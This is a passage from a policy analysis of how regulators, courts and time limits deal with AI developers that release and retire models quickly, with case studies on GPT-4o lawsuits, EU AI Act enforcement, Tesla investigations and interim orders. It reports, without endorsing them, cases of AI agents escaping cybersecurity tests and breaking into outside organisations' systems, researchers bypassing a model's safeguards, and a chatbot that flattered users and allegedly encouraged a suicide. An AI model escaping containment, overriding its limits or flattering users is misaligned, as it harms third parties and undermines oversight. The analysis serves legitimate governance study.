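The pressure on OpenAI over GPT-4o came mainly from private lawsuits. OpenAI released the model in May 2024. An update in April 2025 made it so flattering that users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days without a regulator's involvement. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brought GPT-4o back after paying users protested. OpenAI later said some of them wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

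On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. It was the first suit against the company over a death, and seven more over deaths and psychological harm followed in November.

A week after the Raine suit was filed, OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to pass conversations with distressed users to its slower "reasoning" models. It released the parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the filing and before any court had ruled in the case.

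The suit probably brought these measures forward, but it was not the only cause. OpenAI had announced break reminders and work on detecting distress three weeks before the parents sued. In September, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and six other companies about chatbots and children, and senators held a hearing at which bereaved parents testified. The lawsuit's effect was partly indirect, because it supplied much of the material for the press coverage and the hearing. Even a claim that later fails in court can have this effect, because a complaint makes detailed allegations public on the day it is filed.

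The lawsuits do much less to explain the removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI had already tried to retire the model before the first death claim, then kept it available for almost six months while the suits were pending. A company concerned mainly with limiting its liability would probably have removed it sooner. When OpenAI finally removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it said that very few people still chose it and that newer models had taken over its strengths. Businesses could still use it through the developer platform at that point. OpenAI may have had undisclosed legal reasons, since continuing to sell a product after learning of the alleged harm can look bad to a jury, but the commercial explanation fits the dates better.

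Later models kept the protections for children, and OpenAI added to them. By January 2026 it had introduced a system in most of its markets that estimates whether a user is under 18. It had also reported in October 2025 that a GPT-5 update reduced unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%, by its own measurements. But OpenAI was also loosening some restrictions for adults. In the notice announcing GPT-4o's removal, it promised fewer unnecessary refusals, less "overly cautious or preachy" behaviour and progress towards a version of ChatGPT for adults. Customers were asking for a warmer and less restrictive chatbot while the plaintiffs were calling for a safer one.

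In October 2026, eight months after OpenAI took the model out of ChatGPT, eight state attorneys general sued the company, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaint is about how OpenAI sold the service, so it does not depend on any one model still being available.

### Agents that escaped from tests

The AI Office's first enforcement effort concerns models that caused trouble before or outside their normal release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents (copies of a model that can act on their own) had escaped OpenAI's controls. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded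 four private code repositories.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had entered an outside organisation's systems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. They had internet access, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and informed the organisations four days later.

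Anthropic made its most drastic change ten days before the AI Office gained the power to fine it. That date could have influenced the decision, since developers had known about it for two years. But the company had stronger reasons to stop, because its models were attacking strangers' computers, the victims could sue, and OpenAI's disclosure had already attracted attention.

European Commission officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July (ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). They also said publicly that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). Mätzler notes that the AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and that it asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions about their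 duties on systemic risk.

On 1 October OpenAI said that it had notified more than 100 organisations whose systems its agents might have entered. The requests may have led it to do this sooner, but tracing the activity of hundreds of agents could also have taken until then. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, about outside evaluation, and about the monitoring of how people use the models.

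Reports in October described this as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. By then, Anthropic had released three Opus models after Opus 4.7, which it may retire from April 2027. If the case takes as long as the first one against X, the decision will come around the end of 2028.

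There might be no decision if the AI Act does not apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers both incidents. According to Faisal, Commission officials think the exemption no longer protects the developer once an agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Stanciuc reports a related argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

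The exemption for testing before release is probably strongest for Anthropic's unreleased model. Opus 4.7 went on sale in April 2026, so any later test of it was not a pre-release test. The Act also doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but its drafters had in mind planned trials with real users, and an accidental escape is not much like one. A court could reasonably rule either way.

The outcome of the case affects deterrence more than its length. If the exemption applies, a developer that tests a dangerous model carelessly faces no penalty under the Act, however quickly the AI Office works, though it could still be liable under other laws, such as those on computer crime and negligence. If the Commission's reading prevails, developers will have a reason to improve their test environments for every later model, including those they never sell.

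### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within six weeks of California's SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's own safety framework then required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

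The group could make its accusation within days of the release because the framework and OpenAI's safety report on the model were both public. Most European cases have started much more slowly. But the complaint also shows a weakness in a law that holds developers to their own promises. SB 53 lets a developer respond by making its promise vaguer or weaker, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the next model could comply without being any safer.

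### Inferring deterrence from the dates

The table shows the main changes developers made and the legal position at the time of each. It includes X's response to its €120 million fine, the clearest example of a company changing something after a penalty.

| Change | Legal position at the time | Time taken | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy: privacy notice, training opt-out, age check | Emergency order in force | 4 weeks from the order | Yes, through later models |
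| X: limits on Grok's images of real people | Ofcom's questions, then an investigation | 10 days from first contact | Only partly |
| X: stricter age checks for pornography | Ofcom had raised the fault | Immediate | Ofcom is monitoring it |
| ChatGPT: parental controls | First death claim pending | 34 days from the claim | Yes, through later models |
| X: plan for advertisements and data access | €120 million fine, under appeal | 7 months from the fine to approval of the plan | Due for completion in January 2027 |

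These dates don't show that penalties are ineffective, because the effect of a threat depends on the penalty behind it. X answered Ofcom within five days partly because Ofcom can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block the site. If courts kept annulling fines, companies would presumably take a regulator's first letter less seriously, though perhaps only after several years. OpenAI's 2023 changes came before the 2026 annulments, so they don't show how a developer would respond to the Garante today.

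The order against ChatGPT gave OpenAI more reason to act quickly than a fine would have. OpenAI lost its Italian users from the first day, so the penalty was immediate and almost certain, and OpenAI could end the loss by complying. A company that is fined gets nothing back by paying and can postpone payment by appealing.

The prospect of a penalty also had not deterred the conduct in any of these cases, even where the developer corrected it after a complaint. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in Europe about four and a half years after the GDPR and its fines took effect. X integrated Grok while the Commission was investigating it under the Digital Services Act. A quick correction limits the harm from the current model, but the next developer may still release first and correct later, especially since a quick correction often avoids a fine.

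Successful deterrence is rarely recorded. When a developer delays a release to finish a safety test because its lawyers are worried about a fine, no regulator opens a case and no newspaper reports the delay. A collection of enforcement cases includes only companies that were not deterred, so it would look much the same whether penalties prevented half of all breaches or none. It also omits most of the informal requests for changes from regulators that companies ignored.

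Better evidence of deterrence would come from companies that the regulator had not yet approached, and from later models. If penalties deter, competitors should correct the same fault before the regulator contacts them. DeepSeek did not do so after the Italian case. Successors to the model in question should also be free of the fault from the day of release. OpenAI's privacy options and parental controls have done well by that standard, but they are parts of the ChatGPT service and do not depend on which model answers, so a developer has to build them only once and would need a reason to remove them.

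A model's behavior is much harder to preserve. Training changes it with every release, so a developer has to check again that the new model refuses to undress a stranger in a photo, or responds safely to a user in distress. OpenAI could still use a privacy notice written for GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, but GPT-3.5's safety test results would be weak evidence of how later models behave.

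## What happens to a case once the model is gone?

Retiring a model does not usually protect a developer from fines or damages, but it can leave a court with nothing to order.

### Claims for money and claims for orders

US federal courts dismiss a case as moot once a decision could no longer affect the parties, but a claim for money over past conduct rarely becomes moot. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court let a student continue his suit over a college's speech policy after the college had dropped it, even if he could win only a token sum.

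A request for a court order can become moot, but not just because the company stops the conduct. Under the voluntary-cessation rule, the company must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct is not reasonably likely to happen again. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company had discharged too much mercury into a South Carolina river. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the company had come into compliance and closed the plant. The court held that neither step automatically ended the case, and that a penalty could still protect people near the river by deterring future breaches.

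A developer that retires a faulty model but sells a successor trained by similar methods would struggle to pass this test. It would have a better chance if outside testers had confirmed that the successor lacked the fault.

The FTC can ask a federal court for an order when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019 an appeals court rejected its case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma because the alleged conduct had ended almost five years before the agency sued. A developer that had retired its model could likewise argue that its conduct had ended. The FTC can bring such a case before its own administrative judges instead, but it generally can't obtain a fine there for a first breach.

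European law makes it harder for a developer to escape a penalty. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission may impose a fine when it finds that a developer "infringed" the Act. The model does not still have to be on sale. The Commission's procedural rules also allow it to reopen a closed case if, for example, it relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

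The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the law provided for at the time of the offence, and the AI Act's article on fines has applied only since 2 August 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems before that date, so in its first cases the Commission may have to base any fine on a failing that continued afterwards, such as an inadequate risk assessment, or on a poor answer to its requests for information.

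### Time limits

The European Commission has five years to impose a fine, and even an invitation to a "structured dialogue" restarts that period. The Commission's rules also treat repeated conduct like continuing conduct. If a developer released one model after another with the same deficient documentation, the five years might not start until it had withdrawn or corrected the last of them. In that case, replacing models would give the Commission more time to fine the developer.

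The table compares the main time limits with the pace of Anthropic's Opus line, one model every 57 days.

| Type of case | Time limit | Opus-pace releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act fine | 5 years from the end of the breach, at most 10 | 32, at most 64 |
| US federal civil penalty | Usually 5 years from the breach | 32 |
| New York penalty | Generally 3 years | 19 |
| California claim for injury or death | 2 years | 13 |
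| California penalty owed to the state | Generally 1 year | 6 |

California's SB 53 doesn't set a time limit for seeking penalties, so the state's general one-year limit would probably apply. That is about as long as Anthropic now keeps a model on its developer platform. An attorney general who learned of a breach only when the developer retired the model might already be too late. The limit for federal penalties is longer, at five years, but the Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that it runs from the breach even if the government could not have known about it.

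### Keeping the evidence

Investigators can prove some breaches from documents alone, such as a developer's failure to publish its safety framework, even after the model is retired. Claims about how a model behaved are harder to prove. A family suing over GPT-4o may have the conversations that harmed a relative, but the family's experts would want to run the model again to show that it often answered this way.

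To do that, they need the model's weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases or has in significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives research, safety, users' attachment to particular models and the possible welfare of the models themselves as reasons. It doesn't list evidence for regulators as a reason, but the promise still helps regulators.

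The promise has gaps. It covers an unreleased model, such as one of the three that entered outside organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests, only if the company used the model significantly in its own work. If a company goes bankrupt, its models' weights might be lost. Anthropic could also change the policy, since no law requires it.

A preserved model may still be unavailable to outsiders. Anthropic retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which paying users can still choose in the consumer app and developers can request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised this for other models.

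Other developers have been less explicit. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that the company would keep the weights on a hard drive for historians, which falls well short of a policy. Developers that publish their weights, such as DeepSeek, make the evidence available to the public. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after releasing the model, so anyone with enough computing power can still test it.

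A legal duty to keep weights would cost developers very little. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Protecting the stored copies from theft would cost more, but developers already have to protect their current models.

Neither the AI Act nor the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice expressly imposes such a duty. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must keep documentation on each model, including its architecture, evaluations and safeguards, for ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. If a breach lasted for the year that a model was on sale, the Commission could impose a fine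 up to eleven years after release, a year after the developer could have discarded the documentation.

A model's weights alone would not recreate the product people used. A chatbot's answers also depend on the system prompt (standing instructions the developer adds to every conversation), filters that block some questions and answers, and any tools or stored memories the model can use. Developers change these without releasing a new model. A promise to keep "the model" might also not cover a short-lived version, such as the GPT-4o update in which OpenAI's chatbot flattered users.

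The same model can also answer the same question differently each time. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, an investigator would have to run about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Investigators can therefore use reruns to estimate how likely a harmful answer was, but they need a log to establish what the model told a particular person.

Keeping chat logs raises a privacy problem. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users. Its duty to save new conversations ended that September. A narrower duty to keep only system prompts, filter settings and software versions would involve almost no personal data.

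The European Commission can demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, including the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. It can also set minimum speeds. For a retired model, the developer might have to rebuild the old service, which it could do only if it had kept all the parts. A developer that refuses access risks a fine, but it is less clear whether the Commission could punish one that had innocently deleted the weights before the request. US courts are stricter once a company can foresee a lawsuit. If it then destroys electronic records to deprive the other side of them, the judge may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company.

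### Orders that outlast a model

The FTC can make a company delete models built on data it should not have used, and this remedy can extend beyond the product in question.

| Company | Year | What it had to delete | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Facebook users' data and algorithms derived from it | None |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Face recognition models trained on users' photos | None |
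| WW International (Kurbo app) | 2022 | Algorithms built on children's data | $1.5 million |
| Ring | 2023 | Data, models and algorithms derived from videos it unlawfully reviewed | $5.8 million |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Shoppers' images and models derived from them | None |

Deletion takes away what the company gained from the breach, which a small fine may not. But it takes away little if the company has already replaced the model, as Everalbum had. The company ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. It closed the app in August 2020 and carried on under the name Paravision. In September it released a new face recognition model that, by its own account, used none of those pictures. The FTC announced the deletion order four months later.

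The FTC has not yet used this remedy against a frontier model. A developer can't simply remove specific data from a trained model, so it would probably have to train the model again, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A court might find that excessive if the unlawful data were a tiny part of the whole. None of the companies in the table tested the remedy in court, because they settled or, in Cambridge Analytica's case, did not defend themselves. Authors who sued Anthropic accepted less in a 2025 settlement, in which the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of their books but kept its models.

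Developers often train a new model partly on an older model's answers. If the older model was trained on unlawful data, the new one may benefit from that data without having processed it, and a deletion order would need careful wording to cover the new model. Deletion can also destroy evidence that other claimants need, unless the order lets someone keep a sealed copy.

Orders about conduct avoid many of these problems. An FTC settlement typically lasts 20 years and binds the company and its successors. At the Opus pace, a developer would release about 128 models in that time, and the same order could apply to all of them. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. Facebook's $5 billion settlement was for breaking an earlier order of this kind.

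An order that lasts for years works only if the agency still wants to enforce it. In December 2024, the FTC finalized an order that barred the company Rytr from selling an AI tool for writing customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the order, citing the government's AI policy.

Daily penalties are useful when a company is slow to comply. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can charge a platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, which would be almost $7 million a day for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. The AI Act's article on general-purpose models provides only for fines, although the Commission's procedural rules for implementing it also set time limits for "periodic penalty payments".

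### Regulating the company instead of the model

Lawmakers could avoid some of these difficulties by regulating companies instead of individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that a law on frontier AI should apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research, which their sample text puts at $1 billion a year. They point out that US law already regulates banks and insurers largely in this way because financial products change quickly, whereas it regulates medicines one by one because drug development is slow and changes little from year to year.

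Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument rests partly on the difficulty of defining a new model. A developer may fine-tune an existing model, combine several or connect one to new software. If the law requires a safety report for each new model, somebody has to decide which of these changes count. A broad definition would require a report for every small adjustment, while a narrow one would miss important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on any dangerous new capabilities in the models they are training, storing or offering. Developers would also report major decisions between those regular reports, whether or not they called the result a new model.

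Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about preventive rules, but their approach would also help with late penalties. If a company failed to file a report, the regulator could prove it without running a model, and the breach would still matter after the next model came out. The approach would cover failures that have little to do with any one model, such as the internet access that Anthropic's models had during tests. A general duty to contain tests would apply to both released and unreleased models.

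One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. They admit that they have no very good solution to a second objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheaper models from companies below the threshold. The cost of reaching a given level of ability is falling fast, so this could become a serious gap within a few years.

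A company can also have excellent procedures on paper and still release a harmful model. Showing that careless management caused a harmful answer may take longer than showing that the model gave it. Company-wide duties therefore seem better as a supplement to rules on models than as a replacement for them. SB 53 already combines the two by requiring a company-wide framework and a report on each new model.

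### Tesla's changing software

US investigations of Tesla show how a regulator can pursue a product that keeps changing. The company's Autopilot software steers and brakes, but the driver has to stay attentive. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened an investigation after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. Fortune (2021) reported that in late September Tesla sent out an update that helped its cars recognise such vehicles.

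After Tesla did not file a recall notice, NHTSA told the company in October that it must file one whenever an online update fixes a dangerous defect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). So a carmaker can't legally keep such a defect off the record by repairing it quietly. Several laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, but developers generally don't have to announce that they have corrected a dangerous fault.

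NHTSA continued its investigation despite the update. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. For the most detailed part of the review, investigators used in-car video, event recorders and data logs, so they could establish what happened without running old versions of the software. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. Crashes in which the driver reacted late or not at all occurred with every version of Tesla's hardware. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, a fault in the general design that Tesla's updates up to then had not removed.

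Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began. Because the remedy was another update, it reached nearly all of them (98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). NHTSA was not convinced that the update worked, so when it closed the original case in April 2024, it opened a new one to examine the remedy.

By then, cars with the update had been in 20 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). With the cabin camera covered, the agency's testers could find no difference in when the driver warnings began. One of the new features was optional, and most owners had to switch it on themselves. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of another part of the remedy after releasing it. An AI regulator could have the same trouble with a filter that a developer adds to settle a case and later relaxes.

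There is similar doubt about whether a software update got Waymo's driverless taxis to stop for school buses. Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, but NHTSA found that most of the incidents reported during its investigation happened after that date. In November 2026 the agency began examining whether the remedy was adequate.

Updates can also resolve a minor case. In January 2025, NHTSA began investigating a Tesla feature that lets owners summon their car across a car park by phone. Tesla released the first two of six updates nine days later. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) explains that the agency closed the case in April 2026, after 97 minor crashes and no injuries. The agency said that closing the case did not mean it had found the feature free of defects, and it kept the right to act again.

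The investigation most like a future AI case concerns how Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, performs in glare, fog and dust. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. NHTSA opened its case that October. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes under review. Gaps in the company's data may have hidden other crashes. NHTSA moved the case to a more thorough stage covering more than three million cars, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

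In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version in each car at the time of its crash, a history of how the system had detected hazards since 2020, and samples of the data used to train two versions of its visibility check. For each update, Tesla must say whether it will file a recall and, if not, why. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) lists a penalty of up to $27,874 a day per violation for a late or incomplete answer. A single violation would cost at most about $10 million a year, which Tesla could easily afford.

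AI regulators would find some of this harder to copy. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, while bad advice from a chatbot may leave no trace outside the developer's logs. But regulators could copy NHTSA's questions, one of which required Tesla to describe any relevant update it might send to cars within the next 120 days. Under the same requirement, a developer releasing models at the Opus pace would have to describe its next two.

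## Can regulators act before an investigation is finished?

An interim measure is a temporary order that binds a company while an investigation or lawsuit continues. Regulators have used such orders, or the threat of them, to get AI companies to change their practices within days, or within about six months in the slowest case described here. But the regulator has to act before it has proved a breach, so it may turn out to be wrong.

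### What a regulator has to show

To order interim measures under EU competition law, the Commission must find "at first sight" that a company has broken the rules. It must also show an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, meaning harm that a final decision could not undo. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), a company that ignores an order can be fined up to 10% of its yearly turnover and, as under the Digital Services Act, up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

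The Digital Services Act sets a slightly lower bar. Its Article 70, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, requires an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to a platform's users, but the damage need not be irreparable. In April 2024, the Commission announced that it intended to use this power to suspend a TikTok programme that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok suspended the programme in the EU two days later.

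Under Article 66 of the GDPR, a data protection authority that does not normally lead a company's cases may step in on its own territory for up to three months if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The three-month limit does not apply to an authority that is directly responsible for the company. Norway's authority used Article 66 in July 2023 to temporarily ban Meta from using personal data for targeted advertising. In October the board of European data protection authorities extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

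A US federal court grants a preliminary injunction if the plaintiff will probably win, would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, has more at stake than the defendant, and can show the order is in the public interest. The FTC faces an easier test because Congress told courts to weigh the agency's chance of success against the interests affected and did not mention irreparable harm.

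| Legal basis | Strength of case needed | Harm needed | How long an order lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | Apparent breach | Serious and irreparable harm to competition | A fixed period, renewable |
| Digital Services Act | Apparent breach | Serious damage to users | A fixed period, renewable |
| GDPR, Article 66 | Urgent need to act | Danger to people's rights | Up to 3 months |
| US preliminary injunction | Probable win | Irreparable harm | Usually until judgment |
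| EU AI Act procedural rules | Apparent breach | Serious damage to health, safety or other public interests | No limit stated |

### What the AI Act allows

The European Commission can order interim measures against developers of general-purpose models before an investigation is finished, and an order may keep a model off the market. This power comes from the Commission's procedural rules, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The AI Act's articles on enforcement against these developers do not mention interim measures.

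The Commission can use this power only before it opens formal proceedings, whereas the Digital Services Act requires it to open them first. Uuk (2026) called the limit arbitrary in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, because investigations of complex models take time and the public could be exposed to harm in the meantime, but the Commission kept it. If a developer released a dangerous new model during proceedings, the Commission might have to treat that model as a separate case. The limit also gives officials a reason to delay proceedings. In the case of the escaped AI agents, officials had not opened proceedings by early December, so an interim order was still possible.

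Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also wanted the rules to state that interim measures cover models already on sale. The final text does not state this, and its only example of an interim measure is preventing a model from being made available. A developer could therefore dispute an order to withdraw a model that people already use.

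It is also unclear how the European Commission would punish a developer for ignoring an interim measure. Article 101 of the AI Act lists the conduct that can lead to a fine, but it does not explicitly include disobeying such a measure. A developer could argue that the Commission cannot use procedural rules to give itself a power that Parliament and the member states left out of the Act.

A request under Article 93 may therefore be safer. It requires no finding of urgency, and the Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model without opening proceedings. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to how companies settle EU competition cases. But if the developer refuses the request, the Commission can only fine it, which could take years.

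### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

In October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December. From 15 January 2026, users could reach only Meta's own assistant on WhatsApp, and in February the Commission warned Meta that it might impose interim measures.

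According to Digital Watch's *EU competition scrutiny pushes Meta to reopen WhatsApp AI access* (2026), Meta readmitted its rivals in March under this pressure but charged them a fee. In May it offered them a free month (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, thought the fee was so high that it still shut rivals out in practice. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. Two days later the maker of one assistant, Poke, said it would return to WhatsApp in Europe (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*).

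The order came six months after the investigation opened and almost five months after the ban took effect. At the pace of Anthropic's Opus line, a developer would release three models in six months. The delay was partly because the Commission sent Meta a second set of objections after Meta changed its terms. Italy's competition authority moved faster, issuing its own interim order against the ban in December 2025.

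This was a fairly easy case for an early order. Meta had published the policy, so officials did not need to test a model to know what Meta had done. Meta had also withdrawn existing access, and Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* (2026) explains that regulators can more easily find an abuse in a withdrawal than in a refusal from the start. Ribera pointed out in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that Meta only had to return to what it had been doing until January. By contrast, an order to make a model safer could require technical work that nobody has yet done.

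The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. It covers access to WhatsApp, so it will still be useful after the assistants' developers replace their models many times.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would use a paid service for free, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). Meta appealed in August (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). The Commission published its full decision in October. It had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

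### Training data and the DeepSeek ban

Ireland's data protection authority has used both persuasion and the courts. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' posts, less than two weeks before it was due to start. The authority used the pause to ask the board of European authorities for an opinion on AI training, which the board adopted that December. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta agreed to remove identifying details from the data before it went ahead in May 2025.

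The pause lasted almost a year, long enough for about six releases at the Opus pace. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order extending it, but the court refused in May 2025, after a preliminary assessment that the training was lawful.

Persuasion did not work on X, so in August 2024 the Irish authority brought its High Court case over Grok's training data. This was the first time a lead authority had used such powers in a case about AI. X suspended the training within days, before the permanent agreement in September. But it had already been using the posts for almost three months, and stopping training does not remove what a model has learned.

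Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025 and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data two days later. Despite the order, other companies can run the same models in Italy without sending any data to DeepSeek, because the weights are public.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The fastest intervention came from the US government. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a restricted model, Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic may have had only 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The order was not strictly an interim measure, because the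 government did not publicly accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule.

Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse, which raised fears that attackers could do the same. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of failed talks with the company.

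Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The government lifted the controls in return for the company's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. Mythos 5 became available again only to approved American organisations.

The shutdown lasted 19 days. Anthropic released Fable 5's successor 84 days after Fable 5, so the order took away more than a fifth of the model's time as the newest in its line. Fast replacement makes even a short order a substantial loss for a developer, but it also makes the order easier on customers, who can go back to an older model. Anthropic's Opus models, for example, remained available throughout.

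### How much time an early order saves

None of these early actions has led to a final penalty, so the table takes its late penalties from other cases.

| Action | Counted from | Result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 | The order | Model offline | Same day |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Request for information | Ban | 2 |
| X's training on posts | Court application | X suspends the training | 2 |
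| WhatsApp | Opening of investigation | Rivals readmitted for a fee | 90 |
| WhatsApp | Opening of investigation | Order for free access | 187 |
| X transparency | Opening of proceedings | Fine, now under appeal | 718 |
| Facebook privacy | FTC confirms investigation | Court approves settlement | About 760 |
| Google Shopping | Opening of investigation | Fine upheld on final appeal | About 5,030 |

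The shortest times slightly understate how long regulators took, because officials had usually been talking to the company before the date in the table. Even so, the WhatsApp order took about a quarter as long as the Commission's fine against X. A model that stays on a developer platform for 12 months would still have been on sale after any of the first five actions if the regulator began within five months of its release.

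### Thin evidence and wrongful orders

A regulator that acts early will sometimes stop a harmless product. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that an order would prevent, and C the cost of the order if the product turns out to be safe. The order is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

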